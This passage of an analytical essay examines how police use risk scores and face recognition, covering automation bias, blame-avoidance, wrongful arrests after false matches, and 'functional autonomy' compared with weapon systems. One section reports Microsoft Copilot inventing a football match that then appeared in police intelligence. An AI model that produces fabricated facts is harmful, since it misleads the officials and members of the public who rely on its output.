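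Marciniak concludes that the scores became part of professional judgement rather than replacing it. His interviews support this for enthusiastic users who could inspect the data, but he did not watch them make decisions. Observation would be better evidence because people's own accounts can be wrong, as when the pilots in Mosier's study remembered cues that had never appeared.

### Time, paperwork and rank

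Time pressure is easiest to see in live face recognition. In Stratford, the street team stood close to the cameras, so a flagged person walked past them within seconds. Fussey and Murray point out that placing officers further away would give the control room more time to assess a match, but the team would lose more people in the crowd. Long quiet periods may also make officers more likely to accept an alert. One Stratford trial produced a single alert in ten hours, and the bored control room staff responded immediately, but the match was wrong. Fussey and Murray suggest measuring whether officers accept more alerts after inactivity, since one case is not enough to show this.

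A heavy caseload makes officers rely on risk scores to decide where to look, but it can also keep them from acting on those scores. One offender manager in Marciniak's study valued the scores because his team could not keep an eye on everyone arrested for burglary or robbery. Officers without time to read every file need some way to choose which ones to open. Even so, overworked officers leave many high scores alone because they lack the staff to act on them.

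Accepting the default output also takes less work than overriding it. In VioGén, an officer who accepts the computed level has a set of measures ready, while one who raises it has to form and defend her own view. At the English force, officers who wanted to ignore a high score had to justify this in the meetings that allocated staff. Hotline workers in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's approval to close a case labelled mandatory, but they still closed many. None of these examples isolates the effect of the extra work, because the cases with the most paperwork also had the highest scores.

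Rank can increase a score's influence, because senior officers who know little about an individual case can still read a number. Marciniak found that they used the scores as a reference point in meetings. A sergeant who knows that a man has stopped drinking must then explain why this outweighs his place on the list. In the London trials, however, senior officers had less control over what happened on the street. Several told Fussey and Murray that it was hard, in police culture, to tell uniformed officers how to act there.

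Requiring an explanation can also lead police to rely less on software. Marciniak cites a study by Waardenburg and colleagues (2022) in which police managers expected analysts to explain why a predicted area needed attention. The analysts largely abandoned the automated predictions because they could not give a reason from the forecast alone. Officers seem more likely to comply when they must explain ignoring a score than when they must explain following it.

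Arrest figures may put pressure on officers in a similar way to targets. Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* reports that the British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces in six months, at a cost of over £320,000, and made no arrests from alerts. Fraser Sampson, a former biometrics commissioner, said that success for the police means making arrests. An officer on such a deployment has a reason to act on any alert. Even a wrong alert can lead to an arrest. In one Soho stop, the system had matched the wrong person, but officers found that the person they had stopped was wanted for something else and made an arrest. There is no direct evidence that arrest targets changed how officers judged alerts in either case.

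### Claims about accuracy and the loss of skill

The clearest exaggeration of the system's reliability in the London trials came from the police, although suppliers also have an interest in making their tools sound reliable. Officers giving briefings told colleagues that an alert was never enough to identify somebody. But one of them also claimed that the system was "100% effective" at spotting people on the watchlist, and another praised its accuracy "despite misinformation". Fussey and Murray heard more cautious views from the people who operated the system, and less overconfidence in later trials.

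The supplier may have more influence when a force buys and sets up a tool. Academics told Babuta and Oswald that police may have no access to the data used to train an off-the-shelf product, which makes claims about the product harder to test. One police interviewee worried that forces buy technology based more on opinion than on evidence. Patrol officers have to work with these choices and have little means of checking them.

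Over time, officers might lose the ability to manage without a tool because they no longer practise the skills it replaces, a worry known as deskilling. One of Marciniak's interviewees hinted at this when describing "faceless policing", in which people diagnose problems from a distance without knowing the area. The sergeant insisted that good neighbourhood officers could explain what the data left out, but a new recruit who works mainly from a ranked list might never learn to.

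There is little evidence of deskilling in police work. In the London trials, officers became readier to reject matches as they gained experience, which looks more like learning. However, they had plenty of wrong matches to learn from, and today's officers have very few. López-Ossorio remarked that experienced users trust VioGén more, but they may have either learned that it works or stopped questioning it. To distinguish learning from deskilling, researchers would have to follow the same officers for years and test them at intervals without the tool.

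### The argument from unequal blame

Officers may also follow a score because they fear what will happen to them if they don't. The argument runs as follows:

1. An officer cannot reliably tell which people with high scores will hurt someone, so some of her overrides will come before a tragedy.
2. The score stays on file, where anybody investigating the tragedy will find it.
3. Investigators will blame her more for overriding a high score than for following one that turned out to be wrong.
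4. If she acts on a high score needlessly, most of the cost falls on the person she visits, restricts or arrests.
5. She knows all this and wants to avoid blame.

She therefore has a reason to follow a high score even when her own evidence suggests that the person is harmless.

An invented example shows how strong this reason can be. Suppose the officer thinks there is a 1 in 500 chance that a man with a high score will attack somebody if she leaves him alone, and that being blamed for an attack would be as bad for her as 2,000 hours of extra work. Following the score takes two hours and protects her from blame.

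- Expected cost to her of overriding: 2,000 ÷ 500 = 4 hours
- Cost to her of following: 2 hours

She follows the score, although she thinks it is wrong 499 times out of 500. If every needless intervention also brought her three hours of extra work, such as answering a complaint, following the score would take about five hours of her time. She would then override it, even though her evidence and her opinion of the software would be the same.

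Marciniak's interviews support the second and fifth premises. One chief inspector he interviewed feared that something would go wrong and someone would point to the score and ask, "It was there. Why didn't you do it?" Several other interviewees were aware of the same danger. Marciniak connects this with Michael Power's older argument that organisations under scrutiny replace personal judgement, which is easy to attack, with procedures that are easier to defend.

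The third premise has less evidence. The chief inspector described a fear, and Marciniak reports no case in which a force punished an officer for overriding a score. The inspector was also mainly afraid of failing to notice the score. He was comfortable taking no action on a high score that came from old offences, because "at least we looked at it and made that decision". For him, the score created a duty to look at it and record a reason, which is a much weaker pressure than a duty to obey it.

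The fourth premise holds better for some tools than for others. A man who receives an extra police visit because of his score may never learn why. Someone whom officers wrongly stop after a camera alert usually knows about the mistake, and may complain, talk to reporters or go to court, as Thompson did. But the officer who makes the stop may expect little trouble, especially if she can cite the alert to explain it.

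Fear of blame pushes an officer clearly towards caution only when the score is high. If she accepts a low score, she can point to it after a tragedy, but she has to weigh that cover against the chance that people will still ask why she missed the danger. Raising the score carries little risk of blame, but it takes work and uses up protection that other victims need.

### Bias or self-protection?

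An officer can follow a score to protect herself without overtrusting it, and the same may be true of the Canadian judges and lawyers who preferred risk tools for their own safety. In the invented example, the officer knows the man is almost certainly harmless. Following the score is rational for her, but it may still be a poor use of police time and unfair to him.

If officers defer to protect themselves, they should correct scores that seem too low more readily than scores that seem too high, and they should defer less when needless interventions also get them into trouble. A colleague's written warning should influence them about as much as a computer's, because investigators could find either on file. The hotline workers in Allegheny County fit the first prediction, since they were better at noticing underestimates than overestimates. The street officers in Romford also fit it, since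 they overruled decisions to let people go but never decisions to stop them. Other explanations could also account for this behavior, including a sincere belief that missing a dangerous person is worse than bothering a harmless one.

Self-protection explains more of the officers' compliance with the English risk scores than automation bias does. They opened files, found errors and argued with the rankings, but still felt they had to account for every high score. The early London alerts seem different, because officers accepted poor matches within seconds and had little time to think about their careers. Haste, confident briefings and the minor consequences of a stop probably explain most of what Fussey saw.

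The two can also reinforce each other. An officer who has decided to follow a high score to protect herself gains nothing from reading the file, so she may stop reading it and eventually no longer know whether she agrees with the score. A force could tell them apart by recording officers' own assessments before they see the score, as Rosbach and colleagues did with pathologists. If an officer writes that a man is harmless and then puts him at the top of her list without any new evidence, she may be protecting herself. If she asks to change her assessment as soon as the score appears, it has probably changed her mind.

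## How have wrong outputs led to wrongful arrests and other police errors?

In the American wrongful arrests that have become public, several people usually handled a false match before anyone went to jail. Most cases began with a retrospective search, in which police had a picture of an offender but no suspect. The table lists the steps from the picture to jail, with a check at each step that could have stopped the error.

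| Step | How the error gets through | What could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Probe image | The face is blurred or turned away, or is not the offender's at all | Rejecting poor images and establishing how the picture is connected to the crime |
| Candidate list | The offender is not in the database, so the search returns lookalikes | Asking how many candidates came back and with what scores |
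| Detective's confirmation | The candidate looks right, because the software selected for resemblance | Looking for differences, such as scars or tattoos, and finding out where the person was |
| Photo line-up | The witness picks the lookalike | Finding evidence that does not depend on the face before showing anyone a photo |
| Warrant | The judge reads about the match but not about the doubts | Disclosing the image quality and everything that points the other way |
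| Arrest | Officers elsewhere carry out a warrant in a case they know nothing about | Checking an alibi before asking them to |
| Detention | Proof of innocence waits for a lawyer and a hearing | Interviewing the person and checking records within days |

A wrong match gets harder to spot as a case proceeds. A judge who reads "facial recognition match" in a warrant application may never see the picture it was based on, and a jail in another state has only the warrant.

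### Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and forged identity cards to take money from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photo on a forged card through Clearview AI, which searches billions of pictures from the internet. The search returned a social media photo of Angela Lipps, who lived about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee, according to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*.

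A forged card may not show the face of the person carrying it, so even a correct match might not have identified the thief. The bank cameras, however, had filmed the thief herself. Fargo detectives could have asked West Fargo whether it had searched those pictures too, but they wrongly assumed it had, as their then chief, Dave Zibolski, later acknowledged.

West Fargo police had the same match but declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, which retells a Fox News report on Lipps's lawsuit. A Fargo detective sought charges. He compared the match with Lipps's social media and driving licence photos, according to charging documents summarised in Particle.news' *Fargo Facial Recognition Misidentification Jailed Tennessee Woman for Nearly Six Months*. That comparison could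 add little evidence, because a search for similar faces tends to return someone a detective would also find similar.

Lipps's complaint alleges that she had a neck tattoo and the woman in the footage did not, and that their builds and features differed. According to the complaint, as quoted in Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, no witness from the banks had identified her and no transaction tied her to the thefts. The complaint also alleges that Fargo police presented the match as a positive identification when they sought the warrant, which would have given the judge little reason to ask what other evidence they had.

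US Marshals arrested Lipps on 14 July 2025 while she was babysitting. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before her transfer to North Dakota. Gulf News reports that part of this detention involved probation violations over earlier, unrelated conduct, so the match may not explain all of her time in the Tennessee jail. Particle.news reports that nobody interviewed her in any depth until 19 December. Her lawyer produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee during the thefts, and she was released around Christmas Eve, more than five months after her arrest. Police could have looked for the same records before they asked for a warrant.

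When Fargo police eventually sent the surveillance pictures to the state's intelligence centre, its analysts found other possible suspects, according to *Fargo Police Tighten Facial Recognition Use After Wrongful Jailing From AI Match* (Particle.news). Zibolski admitted errors in March 2026, and the department stopped using results from West Fargo's system. Lipps sued the city and the detective that September. The city declined to comment, and no court has yet ruled on her allegations. Her lawyer said the authorities had dropped the charges but never stated that she was not involved, according to *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026).

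### Jalil Richardson

Lipps went to jail without a single witness against her. Jalil Richardson had two, and two judges found probable cause to arrest him.

On 2 April 2025, a man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a car from a stranger in a supermarket car park, then learned it was stolen when he tried to register it. A patrol officer from the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran surveillance footage through face recognition software. The software returned Richardson, of Charlotte, North Carolina, as an "85 per cent match".

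The buyer picked Richardson from a photo line-up, and the buyer's brother, who had been at the sale, picked him separately. Both had spent about 30 minutes with the seller, according to the sheriff's office in Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case*. That is a far better look than many witnesses get. A judge signed the warrant. At a later hearing, with Richardson and his lawyer present, the buyer identified him again and a second judge also found probable cause, according to the sheriff's office in Action News Jax's *JSO*.

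Police had arrested the wrong man. Time sheets showed that Richardson was at work in North Carolina, nearly 400 miles away, when the seller handed over the car. His lawyer tried for months to present this evidence, according to WSOC-TV's *AI misidentification results in wrongful arrest; man seeks justice*, and prosecutors dropped the case in May 2026. By then he had spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and 53 in Jacksonville, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*. He says he lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children.

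Accounts differ on how much the software influenced the arrest. The sheriff's office calls it one tool among many and denies that it decided the arrest. But in Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him*, Richardson's wife recalls an officer giving the 85 per cent match as his reason for the charge. Prosecutors cited both the match and the two identifications. According to Reason, the line-ups were the only other investigative technique anyone has identified, although the sheriff's office also refers to unspecified "other evidence".

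The sheriff's office also described the similarity score as "a probability rating" of how similar two patterns are, which makes it easy to misread 85 per cent as the chance that Richardson was the seller.

Richardson says nobody tried to find out whether he had been in Florida. A candidate who lives 400 miles away and has no known link to the city is more likely to be a chance lookalike than one who lives nearby, so his whereabouts were worth checking first, though distance alone doesn't clear a suspect because thieves can travel. Detectives may worry that asking a guilty man where he was will warn him, but they can often check work, phone or travel records without speaking to him.

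### Why a line-up is not independent corroboration

A line-up is supposed to test a suspicion based on other evidence. If police suspect an innocent man because his car was near the scene, there is no particular reason he should look like the offender, so a witness's choice in the line-up adds new evidence. But if software picked him out because he looks like the offender, a witness may choose him for the same reason, whether or not he is guilty.

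The other photos in the line-up can make this worse. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, describes this problem in a lawsuit for another man arrested after a false match, the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026). Police choose the other people in the line-up to resemble the candidate, who was selected for resembling the offender. The candidate will therefore usually be the closest to the face the witness remembers.

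An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a witness picks a guilty suspect 60 per cent of the time, an ordinary innocent suspect 10 per cent of the time and an innocent lookalike 40 per cent of the time. Before the line-up, the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent. If the witness picks him, the chance that he is guilty becomes:

- Ordinary suspect: 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.10) ≈ 86 per cent
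- Suspect from a face search: 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.40) = 60 per cent

Now suppose a second witness, who has not talked to the first, picks him too:

- Ordinary suspect: 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.01) ≈ 97 per cent
- Suspect from a face search: 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.16) ≈ 69 per cent

A detective or judge who treats the second case like the first will be nearly certain of a conclusion that is wrong about three times in ten. This may have happened in Richardson's case. The buyer's identification at the hearing added even less, because he had already chosen Richardson's photo.

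When a witness picks the software's candidate from a photo line-up, the choice proves little, especially if the candidate closely resembles the person the witness saw. According to the ACLU's complaint, witnesses wrongly picked the candidate in more than half of the 15 wrongful arrests known at the time. The complaint slightly overstates the problem, though, in claiming that the witness's choice "merely repeats" the match. Witnesses remember a real person, not grainy footage, and may notice a difference that the camera missed. If a witness rejects the candidate, police have a good reason to look elsewhere.

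Useful corroboration of a face match has to come from something other than the face, such as a fingerprint, a payment or a phone's location. Richardson's time sheets were evidence of this kind, and they counted against the match.

### Contrary evidence left out, and a correct match to the wrong man

The complaint quoted above concerns Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, Florida. Police accused him of trying to lure a child from a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles away. His case differs from the others because, if the complaint's allegations are true, the investigating officer checked the match and found evidence against it.

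The search apparently used phone photos of a computer screen showing the restaurant's footage. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office reported "a 93% match". The restaurant's manager had already told the officer that the suspect was a regular customer. When the officer rang him, Dillon said he had never visited the city and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. The officer then asked for licence plate records, which showed neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county over the three days around the incident.

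None of this proves Dillon's innocence, since a guilty man would also deny the crime and could have travelled in somebody else's car, but the complaint alleges that the officer left all of it out of the warrant application. The judge instead read that the manager had picked Dillon from a line-up. The manager had written that she was "100%" sure, but Dillon says he has never been to her restaurant. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

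In another Jacksonville case, the face search correctly identified the man in the photos, but a sex offender had stolen them. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, reported that the offender used a dating app to approach an undercover officer he believed was a 13-year-old girl, and sent the officer two pictures from the man's Facebook page. Police searched for the face and arrested the man, a 38-year-old supermarket assistant manager. After he posted bail, a court ordered him to live apart from his children, according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*.

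A perfect algorithm would have found the same man. Police wrongly assumed that the person in the photos controlled the account, which they could have checked by tracing the account. A more accurate system could make this error more common, because it would more reliably find people whose photos have been stolen.

### How common are such arrests?

The best evidence on police practice comes from a Washington Post investigation published in January 2025. Its reporters identified 75 American police departments that used face recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests. The records from 17 departments were too thin to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the matches. Of the other 23, 15 departments in 12 states had arrested people without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition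 isn’t with the biometrics* gives these figures.

So 65 per cent of the departments with usable records, or 20 per cent of the 75, had made at least one arrest without corroboration. These figures count departments rather than arrests, so a department that did this once counts the same as one that did it a hundred times. Many of the people arrested may have been guilty. The departments that shared good records may also differ from the rest, though it is hard to say in which direction. Careful departments may keep better records, but better records also make lapses easier to find.

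Counts of known wrongful arrests have risen quickly. The Post's investigation listed eight in January 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives at least nine as of March 2026. The ACLU knew of at least 13 other cases, listed in the ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, when the case of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman arrested on behalf of Maryland police, became public that April. Richardson's case brought the total to 15 by 10 June, when the ACLU published *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). In September, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research centre at New York University, put the number at 16 or more, according to Attack of the Fanboy.

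These figures conflict less than they seem to. All are minimum counts, and the federation's was probably out of date when it appeared, since at least 12 of the cases named in the Dillon complaint were public by the end of March. The rise from eight to 16 does not mean that wrongful arrests doubled in under two years, because cases can take years to become public. Police arrested Williams in June 2021, almost five years before her case became public, and Christopher Gatlin in St Louis in August 2021, more than three years before his did.

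Organizations that count wrongful arrests also have to decide which cases to include. The man with the stolen photos was wrongly arrested after a face search, but there was no false match. Another possible case is that of a Nebraska man whom a Kentucky detective allegedly had arrested over a false match. The AI Incident Database's *Wrongfully arrested individuals* includes his case, but the June complaint does not.

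The true number of wrongful arrests is unknown mainly because many defendants never learn that police used face recognition, according to the AI Incident Database's *Police Use of Facial Recognition Software Causes Wrongful Arrests Without Defendant Knowledge*. Nate Freed Wessler, an ACLU lawyer, says police sometimes deliberately avoid making notes about it. A person who is released after a night in custody, or who pleads guilty to get out sooner, may have no reason to look into what led to the arrest. People who found a lawyer or a reporter are therefore overrepresented among the known cases.

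We also cannot calculate an error rate, because we don't know how many arrests nationwide have followed from face recognition. New York's police alone made 2,878 such arrests in their first five years of using the technology, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Sixteen known mistakes nationwide would be a tiny share of the total, but nobody has checked whether the other arrests were also mistakes.

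### Automation bias or careless policing?

Law professor Jeffrey Vagle treats the Lipps case as an example of automation bias. In *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, he argues that police substitute a program's quick answer for laborious investigation, and that relying on such programs also makes it easier to avoid responsibility for mistakes. Biometric Update, which covers the biometrics industry, blames the police rather than the software. It says the software found similar faces, as it was built to do, but officers failed to do ordinary detective work. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the database used in the Florida cases, likewise calls this "a people problem".

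There are good reasons to hold the second view. West Fargo police saw the same match as Fargo police and did not act on it, so the output did not compel anyone to act. The checks that police skipped were basic ones that detectives should make no matter who or what names a suspect. In the Dillon case, the complaint alleges that the officer never showed a photo to the child who had spoken to the offender, and did nothing on the case for six months. Trust in software does not explain either failure. Mistaken witnesses and ignored alibis also put innocent people in jail long before police had face recognition.

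But carelessness and automation bias can overlap. If a detective doesn't check an alibi because the software has given him a name, that is the weak type of automation bias, which Jovchevski and colleagues describe as a kind of negligence. If he would have skipped the check anyway, it is only carelessness. The Post found that some officers seemed to treat the software's suggestions as facts, which suggests that they might have checked more without it, but its reporters had no comparison with other kinds of lead.

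Even when officers have no bias, the software contributes to these arrests by giving careless detectives a suspect when they would otherwise have nobody to arrest. A search through billions of pictures can turn up a plausible match from anywhere in the country. Nothing else connected Lipps to Fargo, and no witness there could have named her. Even if officers are no more careless than before, their carelessness can therefore affect more people.

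Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving detectives identical case files containing a wrong suspect and an alibi that takes some effort to find. Some would be told that the suspect's name came from face recognition, and others that it came from an informant or a colleague. If detectives looked for the alibi less often when told the name came from software, that would point to automation bias rather than ordinary carelessness. Howard's volunteers were swayed about equally by a computer's label and a person's, but they were judging pairs of faces and had no case to investigate.

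Police records could provide a second test. Researchers could compare similar crimes in one department to see whether detectives checked a suspect's whereabouts before seeking a warrant less or more often when the lead came from a face search than when it came from a tip. They would also need records of the leads that detectives dropped, because known wrongful arrests include only cases in which police acted on a wrong lead. West Fargo's decision not to pursue Lipps came to light only because Fargo did pursue her.

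On the present evidence, careless investigation explains the Lipps case at least as well as automation bias does. The Richardson case differs because officers sought further evidence and got two identifications that looked independent. Their main error was misjudging what a line-up can prove. The Dillon allegations come closest to the strong type of automation bias, but they fit confirmation bias just as well, since by Dillon's account the officer said at the start of their call that he was convinced.

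### An invented football match

A similar problem arose in Britain with generated text. In October 2025, Birmingham's safety advisory group barred supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a November match at Aston Villa, on the advice of West Midlands Police. The force's supporting material referred to an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place.

The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs that the force did not use AI and that the mistake came from an internet search. In January 2026 he corrected this, writing that the invented match had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. Anyone who looked up the fixture could have caught the error in a minute. But once the claim was in a police document, it looked like any other intelligence, and even the chief constable did not know where it came from.

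Using the invented match was a commission error, but it probably did not cause the ban. Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, reviewed the force's evidence and found other inaccuracies, including exaggerated claims about disorder when Maccabi played in Amsterdam in 2024. He blamed confirmation bias, finding that the force had looked for material to support a ban. The force was therefore unlikely to scrutinise a false claim that suited its argument much, whether it came from Copilot or a colleague. Guildford retired within days of the review.

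## What is functional autonomy, and when does an advisory tool in effect decide?

Functional autonomy depends on which functions a system performs in practice without effective human judgement, whatever the system is called. In the American wrongful arrests, detectives applied for warrants and judges signed them, so the software formally decided nothing. But an approval adds no effective judgement if the person would have approved the output whatever the evidence showed.

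"Functional autonomy" covers two ideas, both familiar from the debate about autonomous weapons. The better established one is that autonomy belongs to particular functions, such as steering or choosing a target, and not to a whole machine. The other is that a system can perform a function autonomously in practice even though a person formally approves each result. "Functional autonomy" is not yet a settled term for the second idea. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, write of "functional automation". Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns against decisions that are "de facto automated".

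### Which functions run without a person?

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons by two functions, selecting targets and applying force to them without human intervention. After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors trigger the attack when something fits a general profile, such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle.

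A weapon can meet this definition without artificial intelligence. A landmine does, because a footstep or a passing vehicle sets it off and nobody chooses the victim. A missile that only steers itself towards a target somebody has picked does not. Nor does a program that recommends whom to attack, however sophisticated, provided that a person makes the decision. The ICRC paper does not cover computer tools that help people make decisions, or any use of autonomous weapons in law enforcement.

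Hayir, in *Defining Weapon Systems with Autonomy*, explains why autonomy should be judged function by function. Many drones take off and land by themselves while a person controls their weapons. Calling such a drone autonomous would be misleading, as would calling it human-controlled if it also searched for targets by itself. The functions that matter most are those the law regulates most closely, such as choosing a target. Hayir concedes that this approach does not settle how little human control makes a function autonomous.

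Police tools can be divided in the same way. On the January day in Croydon when the Metropolitan Police's cameras scanned about 7,720 faces and produced nine alerts, the software dismissed the other 7,700 or so fully automatically. Only the decision whether to stop somebody involved officers. This division is mostly harmless, since hardly any passers-by are wanted and few would like an officer to study their faces.

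Omission errors matter more when a tool looks for people in danger. If software that screens emergency calls raises no alert, a supervisor has nothing to approve, so a rule that a person must approve every alert does not prevent these errors.

### Five levels of control

The roboticist Noel Sharkey proposed a scale of human control over weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini use a slightly modified version in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* The table adds police examples for comparison, and those at levels 4 and 5 are invented.

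| Level | Weapon | Police comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person finds and selects the target and starts the attack | An officer recognises a wanted man from a photo she has studied |
| 2 | A program suggests several targets and a person chooses which to attack | A detective picks one face, or none, from a candidate list |
| 3 | A program selects the target and a person must approve the attack | An officer accepts or rejects a single live face recognition alert |
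| 4 | A program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can stop it | Software sends a patrol unless a dispatcher cancels it |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks targets with no further human involvement | Software issues fines that nobody reviews |

Amoroso and Tamburrini wanted to make "meaningful human control" more specific. The phrase expresses the demand that people have real rather than nominal control over the use of force. Article 36, a British campaign group, has promoted it since 2013. The group's example of control that is not meaningful is a person "simply pressing a 'fire' button in response to indications from a computer". Many governments adopted the phrase, partly because it was vague enough for states with different positions to accept.

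Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that human control must stop a malfunction from harming civilians, make it possible to hold somebody responsible, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives. They would normally require level 1 or 2 and never accept level 5. States could agree on exceptions for particular weapons and settings. For example, a system that shoots down incoming rockets could operate at level 4, because a person may be too slow to approve each shot. Level 3 could be enough for a target that commanders chose when planning the mission, since the operator then only has to confirm that nothing important has changed.

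A watchlist resembles that last exception. If a court has issued a warrant for a man, somebody has already decided that police should arrest him, and the officer who gets an alert mainly has to decide whether the passer-by is that man. A high risk score leaves the officer with more to judge, because often nobody had considered the person before the software ranked him.

Decisions made in advance can't replace the decision made at the time of action. Dutch government advisers proposed that commanders could exercise meaningful control over a weapon when planning an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that conditions may change after launch, especially where civilians are present. Similarly, a senior officer who approves a watchlist and a match threshold in the morning can't know whom the camera will flag that afternoon.

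The scale describes how people and programs share a task, but not how well the people do their part. An operator at level 3 who approves everything leaves the program in control, and may have less influence than an attentive supervisor at level 4 who often cancels its choices. Giving people more choice also does not guarantee fewer mistakes. At level 2, a person chooses from a list of candidates, but people in experiments often chose badly from such lists.

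### How the Patriot missile system changes category

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and can shoot them down. Blanchard and Bruun use it to show that the same equipment can be either decision support or an autonomous weapon. In manual mode, the system detects and selects a target and an operator decides whether to fire, while in "auto-fire" mode the system fires by itself.

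*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, by Kahn and colleagues, describes the modes in more detail. Operators can identify each radar contact as friendly, hostile or unknown themselves, or let the system do it. In the semi-automatic mode, the system identifies and ranks threats, but a person must order each engagement, which is roughly level 3 on the scale. In the automatic mode, the system fires at anything that meets set criteria unless a person halts it, which is level 4. Changing the mode is therefore enough to turn an advisory system into one the ICRC would call an autonomous weapon.

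The use of Patriot missiles in Iraq in 2003 shows that a system's mode alone does not determine who decides. Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, the system misidentified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of these incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed an attack on a misidentified target. The Army's guidance treated automatic operation as the default, and critics said its training relied on rote drills. Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher's conclusion that, with inadequately trained staff, a semi-automatic system is "de facto a fully automated system".

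That conclusion is a little too simple. An official American review blamed a series of human and technical failures, including displays and software that did not suit the mission. An operator who cannot get good information from a screen may approve a wrong target without trusting the machine too much. Still, the approval step did not stop the missile, whether because of the display, the training or the operator's trust.

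The US Navy's AEGIS system has similar automatic functions, but the Navy relies more on its sailors. Several of them help to identify each contact, and they are taught that parts of the system may fail. While fighting Iranian ships in 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, AEGIS had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one.

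The sailors on the Vincennes made the decision themselves, and it was a terrible one. Functional autonomy concerns how much influence human judgement has, not how good that judgement is. Evidence that police officers often override a tool shows that the tool doesn't decide for them, but not that their overrides are right.

### When approval changes nothing

Blanchard and Bruun compare how autonomous weapons and decision-support systems cause unintended harm. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it attacks unless something stops it. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, the mistake causes harm only when a person believes the output and acts on it. The system's safety therefore depends mainly on how well that person checks the output.

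They warn that speed and automation bias can weaken the operator's check until the operator becomes a "passive approver". The military would then in effect be using the system as an autonomous weapon. They present this as the worst case and do not claim that it usually happens. Much depends on how the military connects the system to its weapons and who must authorise an attack. Because a system's role can vary with its use, they suggest that policymakers look at how people and machines share the work in each case rather than rely on fixed categories.

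The best-known alleged example is Lavender, a system that the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza. According to a +972 Magazine investigation summarised by Human Rights Watch, the system generated tens of thousands of names of people suspected of links to Palestinian armed groups. Intelligence officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name before a strike, often confirming only that the target was male, although they knew that some of the identifications were wrong. One officer described the human contribution as no more than a rubber stamp.

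The Israeli military rejected this account in 2024, denying that it used an artificial intelligence system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. The reporting relies on anonymous officers, and outsiders have no record of approvals and refusals to check either version against. They also can't tell from a written rule how long analysts actually spent on each target.

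If the reporting is accurate, the lack of time was only part of the problem. Confirming that a target is male exposes a mistake only when the target is a woman, so an officer could spend ten minutes on the check and still miss that a man has no connection to an armed group. The Fargo detective's comparison of a face match with Angela Lipps's other photos had a similar weakness, because a lookalike would probably pass it too.

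Automation bias is a mistake a person makes, whereas functional autonomy describes how a decision comes about. If the officers using Lavender had no time to verify anything, Jovchevski and colleagues would not call them biased, but the system would still in effect have chosen the targets. A police officer who thinks a man is harmless but follows his high risk score to avoid blame may also have no automation bias. If every colleague does the same, the scores still in effect determine what the police do.

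Automation bias can also occur without functional autonomy. A careless officer may accept a wrong match from a tool that does not generally decide for her unit, because the unit catches most wrong matches.

### Five tests for a police tool

Human Rights Watch argues that somebody planning an attack can exercise real judgement only with enough training, information and time, and suitable procedures. These conditions can be adapted to policing by asking whether officers have enough time, competence and independent information to assess a tool's output, and the authority to reject it. The tests must also cover whether officers use their judgement in practice. None of these tests has an agreed threshold.

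| Test | What to ask | A sign that the tool decides |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Can the officer finish a real check before she has to act? | Outputs arrive faster than she can check them |
| Independent information | Can she see evidence from outside the tool that could contradict it? | She sees only the match and its score |
| Competence | Can she do the check, and does she know where the tool tends to fail? | She cannot tell a good match from a poor one |
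| Authority to refuse | Can she reject an output as easily as she can accept it? | Only a refusal needs a supervisor's permission |
| Refusals when the tool is wrong | Does she reject wrong outputs more often than right ones? | She rejects both equally often, or neither |

An officer can have the time, information, competence and authority to question a tool's outputs and still approve them all. Nothing in the public accounts of the Lipps case suggests that anyone forbade the Fargo detective to drop the lead, so the failure seems to be his more than the result of an arrangement that left him no choice.

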